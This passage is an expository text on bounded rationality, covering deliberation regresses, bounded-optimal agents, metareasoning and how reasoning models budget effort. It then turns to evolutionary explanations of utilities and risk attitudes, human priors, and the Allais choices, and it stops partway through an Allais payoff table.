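Thorstad thinks people face several decision problems at once, but only at levels where they have options they can take as rational agents, probably the first few. If there were a twelfth level, the rational thing to do there might be nothing. People also don't need an elaborate theory of their own minds to manage their thinking. According to a view Thorstad calls increasingly popular, they manage it largely by responding to feelings that arise as they think, such as a sense that an answer may be wrong.

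This stops the regress, because whether an act is rational no longer depends on what happens at the level above. But the standard at each level is high. In a Syndicate symposium on Thorstad's 2024 book, *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Z Quanbeck objects that people's inquiries rarely maximize expected value, even after allowing for their limits. On Thorstad's view, most people who read celebrity gossip would be irrational, since they could be finding out how to do more good. Thorstad replies that every theory that requires the best option is hard to comply with, and that people can often find good options even when they can't find the best ones. He suggests that those who want a less harsh verdict could treat rationality as a matter of degree.

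Jeremy Shipley, another contributor to the symposium, notes that when a theory judges everything directly, its verdicts will often conflict. A magistrate may be unable both to do what is best in the case at hand and to follow the best general principle. Shipley leaves open whether that is a fault in the theory, but it is awkward for somebody who wants advice. Under such a theory, the hotel guest should search in the quick way and should also book the room that the quick search misses. She can't use the advice about the room without searching further, which would go against the advice about how to search.

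### Who has to worry about the regress?

The regress can stop a machine from ever acting. Suppose a designer programs the bridge robot to decide, before every step, whether that step is worth taking. Deciding also takes steps, and each of those needs its own decision, so the robot never leaves the depot. Mongin points out that infinitely many stages could fit into a finite time if they got shorter quickly enough. If the first took a second and each later one took half as long as the one before, they would all be over in two seconds. But each operation on a processor takes some minimum time, so the robot would run forever. The designer can prevent this by including a step that the robot carries out without first deciding to, such as "compare routes for ten seconds, then take the best one found so far". Since people do act, they evidently take some steps this way too.

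An economist might list five ways of searching for a house and assume that buyers use the best one. Lipman's theorem doesn't justify this, because it shows only that some complete model exists in which the assumption is harmless. The economist still has to explain why thinking wouldn't reduce any doubts buyers have about the five methods. If it would, the model leaves out some of the buyers' options and may predict the wrong choice, like the model of the 500-digit number, which left out the manual.

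Writing a ten-second limit into the robot ends the regress of deliberation but not the regress of justification. Somebody can still ask why the limit is ten seconds rather than five, and then why the designer trusted the tests that favored ten. A robot with a fixed memory can hold only finitely many programs, so in any given environment at least one of them does as well as any program the robot can hold, whether or not anybody knows which it is. This is the idea behind bounded optimality. Looking for that program takes the designer's time, and past some point a better program wouldn't be worth the extra search.

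## Can a designer settle in advance how much the agent should think?

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should follow what he called "type II" rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". His "type I" was ordinary expected-utility maximization. If each second of comparing routes lowers the bridge robot's utility by 0.1, for example, a type II robot stops when more thinking would gain it less utility than it would lose.

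But estimating that gain takes time too. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed that the designer do the optimizing instead, by choosing among whole programs before the agent starts.

### From acts to programs

Russell and Subramanian compare four standards that a designer could aim for:

| Standard | What the agent must do | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the best act at every moment, given what it has observed | Finding the best act takes time |
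| Calculative rationality | Eventually return the act that was best when it started thinking | The answer may come far too late |
| Metalevel rationality | Use the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision | Finding that combination takes time, and is often harder than the original problem |
| Bounded optimality | Run the best program that its machine can run | Somebody has to find the program |

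A chess program can be calculatively rational and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move. Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality as metalevel rationality.

A hypothetical chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory illustrates bounded optimality. It can hold any of 2^67,108,864 programs, and the bounded-optimal one is whichever has the best average result under tournament rules against a given population of grandmasters. That program can play without ever considering whether its method is a good one.

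In general, the value of a program l on a machine M is

V(l, M) = sum over environments E of P(E) × U(the history that results when M runs l in E).

A bounded-optimal agent runs a program with the highest V of all those its machine can run. P and U are the designer's, and the program need not contain either. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) calls this kind of assessment externalist because the probabilities and utilities can be the agent's own but don't have to be. An engineer can stipulate the utilities.

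The agent avoids the regress of deliberation because it just runs its program, without first having to find the best way to think. If the program spends two seconds deciding how long to deliberate, those two seconds are part of the history, so V already accounts for them. Mongin's firm faced the regress because it counted the cost of each rule only at the next level up.

The same program also has to serve for many decisions. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, describe someone who is asked whether a number is prime. She wins $1,000 if she is right, loses $1,000 if she is wrong, and receives $1 if she passes. In their theory, she chooses an algorithm, and her utility depends on its running time as well as its answer.

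If a designer can choose a program to test whether a number is prime after seeing the number, an excellent one always exists. One program prints "prime" and another prints "not prime", both almost instantly, and one of them is right, though she may not know which. If she has to choose before seeing the number, the same program must handle every number she might get, and perhaps no fast program does that well. Type II rationality is similarly odd when applied to a single decision, because the best deliberation may just be the shortest one that happens to end in the right act.

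### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian illustrate bounded optimality with a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The designer has a set of neural networks for reading zip codes, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to sort the current letter using the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

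If the designer knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, the best program is a single network, the most accurate one that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time carries a fixed penalty, the best program is still a single network, the one with the highest accuracy after subtracting its total time penalty.

An uncertain deadline can make it worth running several. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. A fast network takes 1 second and is right half the time, and a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and any other result 0. The fast network alone is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the slow one alone is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the machine runs the fast network and then the slow one, they finish after 1 and 6 seconds, so the program is worth

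0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.61.

Russell and Subramanian proved that at least one best sequence runs the networks in order of increasing accuracy, and they gave an algorithm that finds such a sequence. They also simulated a sorter with 40 networks to choose from. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when the letters arrived less regularly.

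The proof shows that no other list of these networks does better. It doesn't rule out a better program of some other kind, and it assumes the networks' accuracy, their running times and the distribution of arrival times are known.

### What is the radio report worth?

The value of information is how much an agent's expected utility rises if it can learn something before it acts. The bridge robot's expected utility is 8 without the site office's report and 9.02 with it (0.26 × 7 for going round after a "closed" report, plus 0.72 × 10 for crossing after a correct "open" report). The report is therefore worth up to 1.02. The robot should listen if the battery power this uses is worth 0.5, but not if it is worth 1.5.

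Suppose listening doesn't reduce the robot's utility, but working all this out reduces it by 0.3. If the robot does this work on every trip, its expected utility is only 8.72 per trip. The designer can instead do the work once and install the resulting rule, "listen, and go round if the probability of closure is above 0.3", along with the probability of closure given each of the two messages. If the designer's work reduces utility by 30, that averages 0.3 per trip over 100 trips and 0.03 over 1,000.

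The robot now maximizes expected utility without calculating it. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, the principle specifies only which acts to choose, and habits or plans can be low-effort ways of choosing them. A designer can even adjust the utilities to save effort. For instance, an agent that cares enough about obeying orders can reliably maximize expected utility by doing as it is told.

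Some information is valuable only because it makes a calculation easier. Halpern and Pass describe a safe containing a secret number worth $1,000,000 to whoever learns it. The combination is 40 binary digits long, and there is time to try only 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. The chance of opening the safe is therefore about one in a million, which is worth about $1. If somebody reveals the first 20 digits, the agent can try every remaining combination and is certain to succeed. Yet the usual way of valuing information seems to make those digits worth nothing, because they contain no information about the secret number. Halpern and Pass capture their value by letting the agent be uncertain about what its algorithms will achieve, so that the digits count as information about which algorithm will work.

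### Estimating the value of one more computation

A designer can't work out every case in advance for an agent that plays chess or Go, but can give the agent a rule for deciding whether to keep thinking. Metareasoning systems do this by estimating the value of a computation, which is the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the utility the agent loses by computing.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the problem as a sequence of choices. At each point the agent can either run another computation, which uses resources and may change its beliefs, or stop and take the act that looks best. Solving this exactly usually takes too long, so Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, evaluated each computation as if it were the last, a shortcut called the single-step assumption. They showed that the assumption is "untenable in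 general". Even so, their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

The shortcut can fail, for example, when the bridge is new. The robot knows nothing about how often crossings succeed, so it treats every success rate as equally likely and values the short route at 5. The long route is still worth 7. The robot also has a simulator in which crossings succeed exactly as often as in reality, and each run lowers the robot's utility by 0.01.

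If the first simulated crossing succeeds, the value of the short route rises to 6.67, which is still below 7. One simulation can't change the robot's choice, so under the single-step assumption it is a waste of 0.01, and the robot goes round at once. But two successes in a row would raise the value to 7.5, and the probability of that is 1/3. Suppose the robot runs a second simulation only if the first succeeds, and crosses only if both do. It then expects

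(1/3) × 7.5 + (2/3) × 7 = 7.17,

less an average simulation cost of 0.015. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes models of human planning that avoid this mistake by including the later computations that a computation makes possible.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that whenever the short-sighted rule recommends another computation, the best policy does too. The rule may therefore stop too early, but it never continues too long.

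They also prove that the best policy's average number of computations is no more than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a computation. If the robot knew beforehand whether its crossing would succeed, it would expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5, a gain of 1.5. It should therefore run no more than 150 simulations on average. For problems like this one, Hay and colleagues give an absolute limit as well,

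λ(1 − λ)/c − 3,

where λ is the value of the known option and c the cost of a simulation, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.7 and c = 0.001, the robot should never run more than 207.

Other problems have no such limit. Suppose the robot knows that crossings succeed either one time in three or two times in three, and the long route is worth 5. Each simulated success doubles the odds of the higher rate, and each failure halves them. If successes and failures keep alternating, the robot keeps returning to the uncertainty it started with, and if each simulation takes little enough computation, it should run another every time it returns there. The best policy eventually stops with probability 1, but the designer can't name a number of simulations that will always be enough.

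Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which can plan any number of computations ahead, but only for one act at a time. It would find the robot's two-simulation plan. In tests with 25 options, it did much better than the short-sighted policy. It also did better than methods borrowed from gambling problems, where every trial is a real bet. Those methods tend to run too few simulations of options that look bad so far, although simulating a bad option takes no more computation than simulating a good one. They also have no built-in stopping rule.

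The researchers had no prior probabilities for Go, so they used an upper limit on the value of each simulation. When that limit fell below a threshold, their program stopped thinking about the move and saved the unused simulations for later moves. The program could decide how long to think about each move because the researchers had chosen the threshold beforehand, testing different values in thousands of games against a standard method on a small board. With a threshold of one in a million and 10,000 simulations per move, the program won 64% of its games.

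### How AI systems decide how long to reason

Designers disagree about how much to fix in advance. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* notes that most programs that search for a plan while acting have a fixed policy on how much of the plan to commit to. One well-known algorithm always takes a single step and then searches again, while others always follow the whole path they have found. The paper explores letting the program decide how much to commit to as it runs.

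The same choice arises for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. More reasoning often helps with hard problems, but it takes time and money and doesn't always improve the answer. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether such models ration their effort sensibly. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, mostly in mathematics, with a point value for each question and a single limit on total reasoning. A good strategy would be to prioritize questions worth many points for little work and give up on those that were taking too long.

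The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared, with an average correlation of 0.68 between the order on the page and the order of work. The correlation between a question's points and the effort spent on it was 0.00 in the shortest exams and only 0.11 in the longest. Five of the seven models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and these seriously attempted 80% of the questions in the 5-question exams but only 40% in the 20-question ones. The other two were versions of DeepSeek-V4. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it toward the more valuable questions. The study didn't include the leading closed models, which may do better.

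Some researchers train the model to decide, before it starts, how much to think. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught models to predict how much reasoning a problem would take and whether it was worth attempting, then trained them further under a strict limit. *MetaCtrl* (2026) instead uses a controller that keeps reassessing whether to continue, on the grounds that nobody can prescribe the right amount of reasoning beforehand.

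Thinking about what to think about can be worth the effort. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent with an explicit component that chooses which work to do next. The researchers tested it with three leading models on four benchmarks, and at the main budgets the agent beat the version without that component in every comparison. They conclude that as runs get longer, this choice "becomes work in its own right".

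### The designer's own search

Like the original bridge robot, each of these agents runs its top level without evaluating it, and so avoids the regress of deliberation. The designer still faces one, because V counts the cost of everything the program does but not the cost of finding the program. Suppose she has a program that earns 9.02 per trip, and another week's work, at a cost of 30, would produce one that earns 9.05. The extra week pays off if the robot will make 2,000 trips, but not if it will make only 500. However, she doesn't know beforehand what a week's work will produce. She could spend time improving her estimate, but then she would have to decide how much time to spend on that.

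Halpern and Pass allow the difficulty of finding an algorithm to count against it, since some algorithms are more obvious than others. This gives the designer a better standard, but to apply it she would have to know how hard each algorithm is to find before she has found it.

The mail sorter avoids most of this difficulty because its designer chooses only among lists of 40 networks, which takes the algorithm on the order of a million steps. Nobody can search all the chess programs that fit in 8 megabytes. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve in larger classes of programs, so they also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets this standard if speeding up its machine by some fixed factor would make it do at least as well as any rival in all sufficiently complex environments.

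Under this standard, the designer doesn't need to know when the letters will arrive if she uses a faster machine. She can have the sorter run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on. Suppose the next letter comes after 5 seconds. The first four programs would take up to 15 seconds on the original machine, but at most 3.75 on one four times as fast. The faster sorter has therefore finished the 8-second program, which is at least as good as anything the original machine could have done in 5 seconds.

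She still needs to know how accurate the networks are, but Russell and Subramanian show that small errors do limited damage. If each network is within 0.01 of the best possible for its running time, and each estimate of its accuracy is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best by at most 0.03. This result assumes that future letters resemble those in the training data, which Russell and Subramanian acknowledge is too restrictive an assumption for learning agents in general. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) also considers tasks that change while the system is still working on them.

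The bridge robot's installed rule has the same weakness. If the office becomes careless and its reports are right only half the time, the robot goes round on half its trips for no good reason. It then averages 7.5, less than the 8 it would get with no radio. If the reports stay reliable but repairs reduce closures to one day in fifty, a "closed" report should raise the probability of closure only to 0.16. The threshold of 0.3 is still correct, because it depends only on the utilities. But the stored probability of 0.69 for a "closed" report is now wrong, so the robot goes round when it should cross.

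The designer could have the robot compare the reports with what it finds at the bridge, and recalculate if they disagree too often. But the robot takes the long route after a "closed" report, so it never finds out whether that report was false unless the designer sometimes sends it to the bridge anyway. Each of these visits has an expected loss of 3.9 by the original figures, and the designer has to decide in advance how many are worth making.

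## Where do people's probabilities and utilities come from?

Babies are born with likes, fears and ways of learning. No designer set their first probabilities or utilities, but natural selection explains many of these inborn traits. A trait becomes more common if children tend to inherit it and people who have it leave more surviving offspring than people who don't. Some economists have applied this reasoning to utility functions, treating selection as the designer of an agent that makes choices.

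### The economists' model

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare natural selection to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The owner wants profit but can't follow the firm from day to day, so he hires a manager who can and pays him in a way that makes profitable decisions attractive. Similarly, selection sets the individual's utilities and leaves the individual to choose the acts. Fitness, roughly the number of offspring who survive to reproduce, corresponds to profit.

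Individuals help determine their own probabilities and utilities because local conditions change faster than natural selection can follow. A forager can see which bushes have berries this week, but she could not inherit that information. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, point out that a person's best investment can change from clearing fields to learning a programming language too quickly for selection to keep up.

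They also explain that design is a metaphor for natural selection. Utility functions differ from person to person, and children inherit them. A function that leads to more offspring spreads, and if enough new variants appear, the one with the highest expected fitness eventually takes over. An economist can therefore predict the outcome by asking what function a fitness-maximizing designer would install. Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward function was similar, except that their computer actually compared the candidates.

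### Why do people value more than offspring?

People want food, warmth and prestige for their own sake, even though the obvious utility for such a designer to install is the number of offspring. With that utility, people would value food only as a means of having children. People will also give up children to get more of other things. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, cite the fall in birth rates as incomes rose.

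One explanation, from Robson and Robalino, is that a lifetime contains too few births to learn from. Suppose diet A gives a person two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and diet B reverses these probabilities. Someone who cares only about offspring, and knows nothing about the diets, tries each once and keeps the one that did better, tossing a coin if they tie. She ends up with the worse diet one time in three. Someone who inherits a taste for A always eats A and has 1.67 offspring on average, compared with 1.56 for the person who has to learn which diet is better.

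In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) trace the problem to mistaken probabilities. In their model, a person can accept or reject an option, such as a risky chance to eat. She succeeds if she lives long enough to reproduce, which has probability p if she accepts and q if she rejects. She gets a signal about each probability and uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, and accepting adds utility y whatever the outcome. Selection can adjust y, which in this example is her liking for food, but not how much she trusts each signal.

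If she estimates both probabilities correctly, the best value of y is 0, and she eats only because eating helps her to succeed. In one example, she misestimates q. She sees p exactly, and it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true value of q is always 1/3, but her signal about it is noise, also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With y = 0, she accepts whenever p is above the noise and succeeds 50% of the time, which is no better than always accepting. When she thinks the two probabilities are equal, p averages 1/2 while q is only 1/3, so she should lean toward accepting.

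The best value of y is 1/3, which makes her undecided when p is 1/3 below her estimate of q. In those cases p averages 1/3, the same as q, so she is right to be undecided. Her success rate rises to 52.5%. Someone who knew q would reach 55.6%.

The liking for food corrects a person's errors in close cases but doesn't measure how much eating contributes to survival. Samuelson and Swinkels add that a person who enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship.

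Some people like carrots a little more than others, and selection can act on that difference without anybody understanding nutrition. Correcting people's beliefs directly, by giving them inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects, would take far more trial and error.

A person may also rely on the same liking in situations where she makes different errors. Suppose she judges the dangers of hunting well but the risk of famine badly. A strong liking for steak would send her on reckless hunts, and a weak one would let her ignore a steak within reach. She does better with a moderate liking plus a dislike of leaving a steak uneaten in front of her. Her utility then depends on the options she turns down as well as the one she takes. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is why cashews are hard to resist on the table and easy to leave in the pantry.

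### The simplest formal version

Rayo and Robson assume that people reason well from what they know, but don't know everything relevant. Their model gives nature a signal s, which stands for facts that stayed the same over many generations, such as the energy in fatty food. The individual has a signal t about local conditions. In the simplest case, the best act is an unknown number σ, and choosing x produces fitness

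y = −(x − σ)².

Suppose x is how much to eat before winter. The ancestral signal suggests 10 units and the individual's own observations suggest 4. Let λ be nature's share of the total reliability of the two signals. Somebody who had both would choose λ × 10 + (1 − λ) × 4, which is 7 if the signals are equally reliable. The individual has only the 4, but she makes the same choice if her utility function is

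U = y − [λ / (1 − λ)] × (x − s)².

With λ = 0.5, the bracket equals 1, so she minimizes (x − 4)² + (x − 10)² and eats 7 units. Eating about 10 units appeals to her, and she doesn't need to know that the 10 came from her ancestors' experience. If the ancestral signal were nine times as reliable as her own, the bracket would be 9 and she would eat 9.4 units.

The model implies that selection should act most strongly where ancestral information is most reliable relative to a person's own. Rayo and Robson's example is a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, though rivers are the greater danger overall. The hiker seldom has a good reason to approach a bear but often has one to cross a river, so the decision to cross depends more on what the hiker can see.

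A concern for status can arise in the same way. Suppose a second person sees her neighbor eat 7 units, while her own observations suggest 1. If all the signals are equally reliable, she should give her neighbor's example a weight of 2/3 and her own signal 1/3, and so eat 5 units. A dislike of differing from her neighbor produces this choice. If the ancestral signal is nine times as reliable as each person's own, she should give her neighbor's example a weight of 10/11. Rayo and Robson connect this with experiments on monkeys, which have no inborn fear of snakes or flowers. Monkeys readily learn to fear snakes by seeing another monkey react fearfully to one, but are much harder to teach to fear flowers this way.

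People could instead have inherited the same ancestral information as a prior. A person who valued only offspring, but began life expecting the best amount to be about 10, would also eat 7 units after seeing the local evidence. We can't tell from such choices whether she inherited a probability or a utility, just as we couldn't tell from the bridge robot's choices which numbers it stored. Rayo and Robson rule out the inherited belief because people plainly aren't born knowing such facts. They allow that people may have inherited utilities instead by historical accident.

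### Independent and shared risks

These models assume that individuals maximize expected utility. Selection can explain that too, but the explanation depends on whether people's risks are independent.

Suppose there are two types of people who reproduce asexually and live for one generation. The gambling type has 1 or 3 offspring, with equal probability. The safe type averages 1.8, with four in five people having 2 and the rest having 1. If the population is large and each gambler's result is independent of the others', about half the gamblers have 1 child and half have 3. Their numbers therefore double every generation, and they outgrow the safe type.

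Now suppose that one coin toss decides the result for all the gamblers at once, as the weather might. Their numbers triple in good generations and stay the same in bad ones. Over one good and one bad generation they triple, which is equivalent to growing by a factor of √3 (about 1.73) each generation, so the safe type now grows faster.

| | Growth per generation | Growth over 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
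| Gamble, independent risks | 2 | 1,048,576 times |
| Safe type | 1.8 | about 127,000 times |
| Gamble, shared risk | 1.73 | 59,049 times, with ten good and ten bad |

The shared gamble still multiplies the population by 1,048,576 in 20 generations, averaged over every possible sequence of tosses. But rare runs of luck account for much of that average. The probability that the gamblers are ahead of the safe type is 41% after 20 generations and about 1% after 1,000.

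The difference matters because population growth multiplies from one generation to the next. By contrast, the owner of a hundred bridge robots adds up their deliveries, so if she cares only about the average total, it doesn't matter whether they all meet the same closed bridge or different ones.

When risks are independent across individuals, selection favors the type with the most offspring on average. Robson and Robalino show how this leads to expected utility for other goods. Suppose that no meals, one meal and two meals a day lead to 0, 1.5 and 2 expected offspring. An even chance of two meals or none gives 1 expected offspring, less than the 1.5 from one certain meal. Selection therefore favors a person who maximizes expected utility with 0, 1.5 and 2 as the utilities. She is cautious about food, although risk in the number of offspring doesn't affect selection.

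This result does not hold when risks are shared. Each gambler has an even chance of 1 or 3 offspring whether her gamble is independent or shared, so a utility function that depends only on her own offspring must value the two gambles equally. But if everybody has to make the same choice, selection favors taking the independent gamble and refusing the shared one.

A mixture does better still. If three eighths of a population take the shared gamble and the rest play safe, the average number of offspring is 1.5 in bad generations and 2.25 in good ones. Growth is the square root of 1.5 × 2.25, or about 1.84. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, show that people with different utility functions can produce such mixtures without coordinating. On a standard scale of risk aversion, where 0 means indifference to risk, a population spread evenly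 from 0 to 2 grows at nearly the best possible rate whatever the gamble. In this example, about 37% of them would take the gamble, close to three eighths. On this account, people differ in their attitudes to risk partly because varied populations grew faster.

The successful type also maximizes expected utility if outcomes include how everyone else did. Robson and Robalino describe a result by Philip Curry, in which this type maximizes the expected value of its own offspring divided by the population average. In the mixed population, a gambler's ratio is 1/1.5 in a bad generation and 3/2.25 in a good one, which averages 1. A safe person's ratios are 1.8/1.5 and 1.8/2.25, which also average 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

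The distinction depends partly on how the model treats time. Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes found that it disappears when births and deaths happen continuously, at rates that don't depend on age. Robson and Samuelson later showed that it generally returns when those rates depend on age, as they do for humans, who can't reproduce until well into their teens. The population model in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* suggests that stronger selection can promote risk-seeking, and that two strategies may often coexist.

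### Do people treat shared risks differently?

Robson and Robalino report an experiment by Ryan Oprea and Robalino. Each participant stacked up to 50 boxes, and a laser then fired at a random height. The participant was paid for every box if the laser missed the stack and got nothing if it hit. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes. Participants playing alone stacked 19.5 on average.

They stacked fewer when their choice also set the stacks of 30 other people facing the same laser. They were also more cautious when they chose only for themselves but shared the laser with the other 30, which reluctance to gamble for others would not explain. In another version, the participant's stack hung from the ceiling, so she tended to win when the others lost. The theory predicts more risk-taking here, and the average rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. The effect of choosing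 for the group was about as large as the usual difference between men and women in such tests.

Robson and Orr (2021) apply the same idea to the stock market, where a crash hits many investors at once and people invest far less than their caution in other contexts would suggest.

For deaths, McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, calculate how much worse a shared risk is. If a disaster kills a proportion p of the people who carry a gene, selection weights those deaths more heavily than independent ones by a factor of

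−ln(1 − p) / p.

For a disaster that kills 60%, the factor is about 1.5. They also imagine a population in which everyone travels regularly, either in separate cars or together in one plane. If the plane crashes, everyone aboard dies. When the plane is ten times safer than a car, the most successful gene makes its carriers fly on 90% of journeys and drive on the rest, even though each carrier would be safer always flying.

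After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which by one estimate caused 1,595 additional road deaths. McNamara and colleagues suggest that people evolved a dread of disasters that kill many people at once because a single disaster could once kill much of a person's kin. This explanation requires that early human groups were fairly isolated or suffered the same disasters. If people moved freely between groups that suffered disasters separately, a disaster in one group would have been more like an independent risk. Today, avoiding planes makes evolutionary sense only for someone who flies with a large share of her close relatives.

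### Expectations people may be born with

If inborn beliefs are as hard to produce as Samuelson and Swinkels think, people should inherit few detailed probabilities. They say a basic knowledge of grammar is a likely exception, and note that a couple of dozen pages could describe it fairly completely, while even today's limited knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands.

Expectations about other people's minds may be another exception. Infants look longer at events that surprise them, and Robson and Robalino cite a study of looking times which suggests that 15-month-olds understand that someone can hold a false belief. Psychologists dispute the age, because children under four usually fail when asked where a person will look for an object that was moved in her absence. In another study, infants watched an adult enjoy one food and show disgust at another. The 14-month-olds offered her the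 food they liked themselves, while the 18-month-olds offered the one she had enjoyed. The younger infants seem to have assumed that everyone shared their tastes.

None of these studies tested newborns, so learning could explain part of the results. Children of the Baka, a hunter-gatherer people, also begin to pass false-belief tests at around five, which suggests that the ability doesn't depend on being raised in one particular culture.

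### Priors from experience

Experience must supply most of what adults expect. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 students to predict totals from a single number, such as how much a film will take altogether if it has taken $10 million so far. They compared the answers with predictions from Bayes' theorem, using real data as the prior. They assumed that a person is equally likely to come across the film at any point in its run, and took the median of the resulting distribution as the best prediction.

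The best way to predict a total from the amount so far depends on the prior. Life spans cluster around 75 years, so 75 is a good prediction for a man of 18 or of 51. Most films earn little and a few earn a fortune, so the best prediction of a film's total takings is about 1.5 times what it has earned so far. The same rule works badly for life spans, since it would predict that a ten-year-old girl will live only to 15.

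The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the best ones for life spans, film takings, film running times, the lengths of poems and terms in the US House of Representatives. Their predictions for the reigns of pharaohs were too high. The prior probability of a reign of T years is roughly proportional to T × e^(−T/β), where a larger β means longer reigns. Applying Bayes' theorem divides this by T, which leaves e^(−T/β) for every T longer than the reign so far. The median is then the reign so far plus 0.69β. Historical records give a β of 9.34, so the best prediction adds about 6.5 years. Other students thought a typical reign lasted 30 years, which corresponds to a β of 17.9 and adds 12.4 years. With that β, the formula closely matched the first group's predictions, so they seemed to be using the right method but overestimating how long reigns typically lasted.

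The match between the students' medians and the Bayesian predictions may be weaker evidence about individuals than it seems. In a reply to *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) simulated people who remember only two examples. A simulated person who remembers poems of 5 and 12 lines, and hears line 7 of another poem, rules out 5 and predicts a length of 12. If she hears line 20, both examples are too short, so she adds 30% and predicts 26. The medians of these simulated groups matched the students' medians better than the Bayesian predictions did in six of eight topics. One failure was the prediction, from the 30% rule, that a man of 96 would live to 125.

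Well over a hundred people answered about each subject, so the group's median could be accurate even if each person knew very little. Mozer and colleagues showed that the averages don't require anyone to carry an accurate prior, but without the individual answers they couldn't show that people really use two examples. The students must have learned their expectations about film takings, well or badly, from films they had heard about, since nobody inherits such expectations.

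### What learning and culture add to utilities

Evolved utilities can adjust to experience. Robson and Samuelson argue that the brain can produce feelings only within a limited range, and that people confuse options whose utilities are too close together. A person therefore chooses better if her utility rises steeply across the outcomes she is currently likely to face, and if the steep part moves when her circumstances change. Robson and Robalino simulated a person whose prospects improve permanently. Her average utility rose sharply, then sank back to its original level. On this account, natural selection produced a rule for changing basic utilities, which expected utility theory lacks.

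Other values come from what people learn. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) begins with simple evolved mechanisms, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. People add learned associations, beliefs and social norms, which let them respond to distant or abstract consequences. Rayo and Robson, for example, class money as fundamentally a means to other things, so its utility is derived. But a child who learns from her parents that thrift is good may never learn their reasons. Thrift then works as a basic utility for her, much as the site manager's 7 did for the robot once the designer had copied it in.

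Robson and Robalino describe a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries that found large differences in patience and other preferences. Later work found bigger differences between populations whose ancestors separated longer ago. The cause is unclear, because these populations have had longer to diverge in both culture and genes. Robson and Robalino theorize that high mortality among a people's ancestors favored impatience, since a person who waits for a reward may die before it arrives. They ask whether mortality was once lower in Sweden, where people are unusually patient, than in Egypt, where they are not, but they have no data to settle the question.

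### Where the likeness to a designer ends

A designer can mistype a prior because she has a particular number in mind. Natural selection can't make this kind of mistake, because it has no intentions. It can explain why a couple enjoy sex, but that doesn't make having children their real goal, and they aren't disobeying anyone when they use contraception.

A designer can also rewrite a whole table at once, whereas natural selection can only spread variants that happen to arise. Samuelson and Swinkels expect most of these variants to be small changes, such as liking steak slightly more.

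It is also doubtful that selection produced anything like a table. Heylighen argues that evolved values are many separate mechanisms, which act on different problems over different periods, and that the brain never combines them into one utility. Robson and Robalino instead apply the stored-quantity reading to people, holding that utility exists as measurable brain activity that drives choice. The models of nature and the individual don't show which view is right. Rayo and Robson prove that a certain utility function would lead to the best choices, but a brain could make the same choices without containing that function.

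Finally, selection shaped people for conditions that have largely disappeared. Rayo and Robson claim only that their arrangement would have worked well for hunter-gatherers, and say that contraception in particular may have changed that. When the owner moves the bridge robot to a port, the designer can look up the new closure rate and correct the prior right away. But selection changes people's utilities only as some people leave more descendants than others, so a taste that suited foragers can last for hundreds of generations after people stop foraging.

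## Where does human decision-making depart from this structure?

Since the 1950s, experimenters have found several common patterns of choice that don't fit together as the representation theorems describe. People's choices would fit together this way if evolution, learning and culture had given each person one set of probabilities and one utility function, as they could in principle have done.

### The Allais choices

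In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make in a way no utility function can explain. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, put a version to students in Nairobi. The smaller prize was 10,000 Kenyan shillings, about $80 and a month's income for the median participant. The larger was 50,000 shillings. Each option works like a draw from a bag of 100 balls:

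| | 89 balls | 10 balls | 1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
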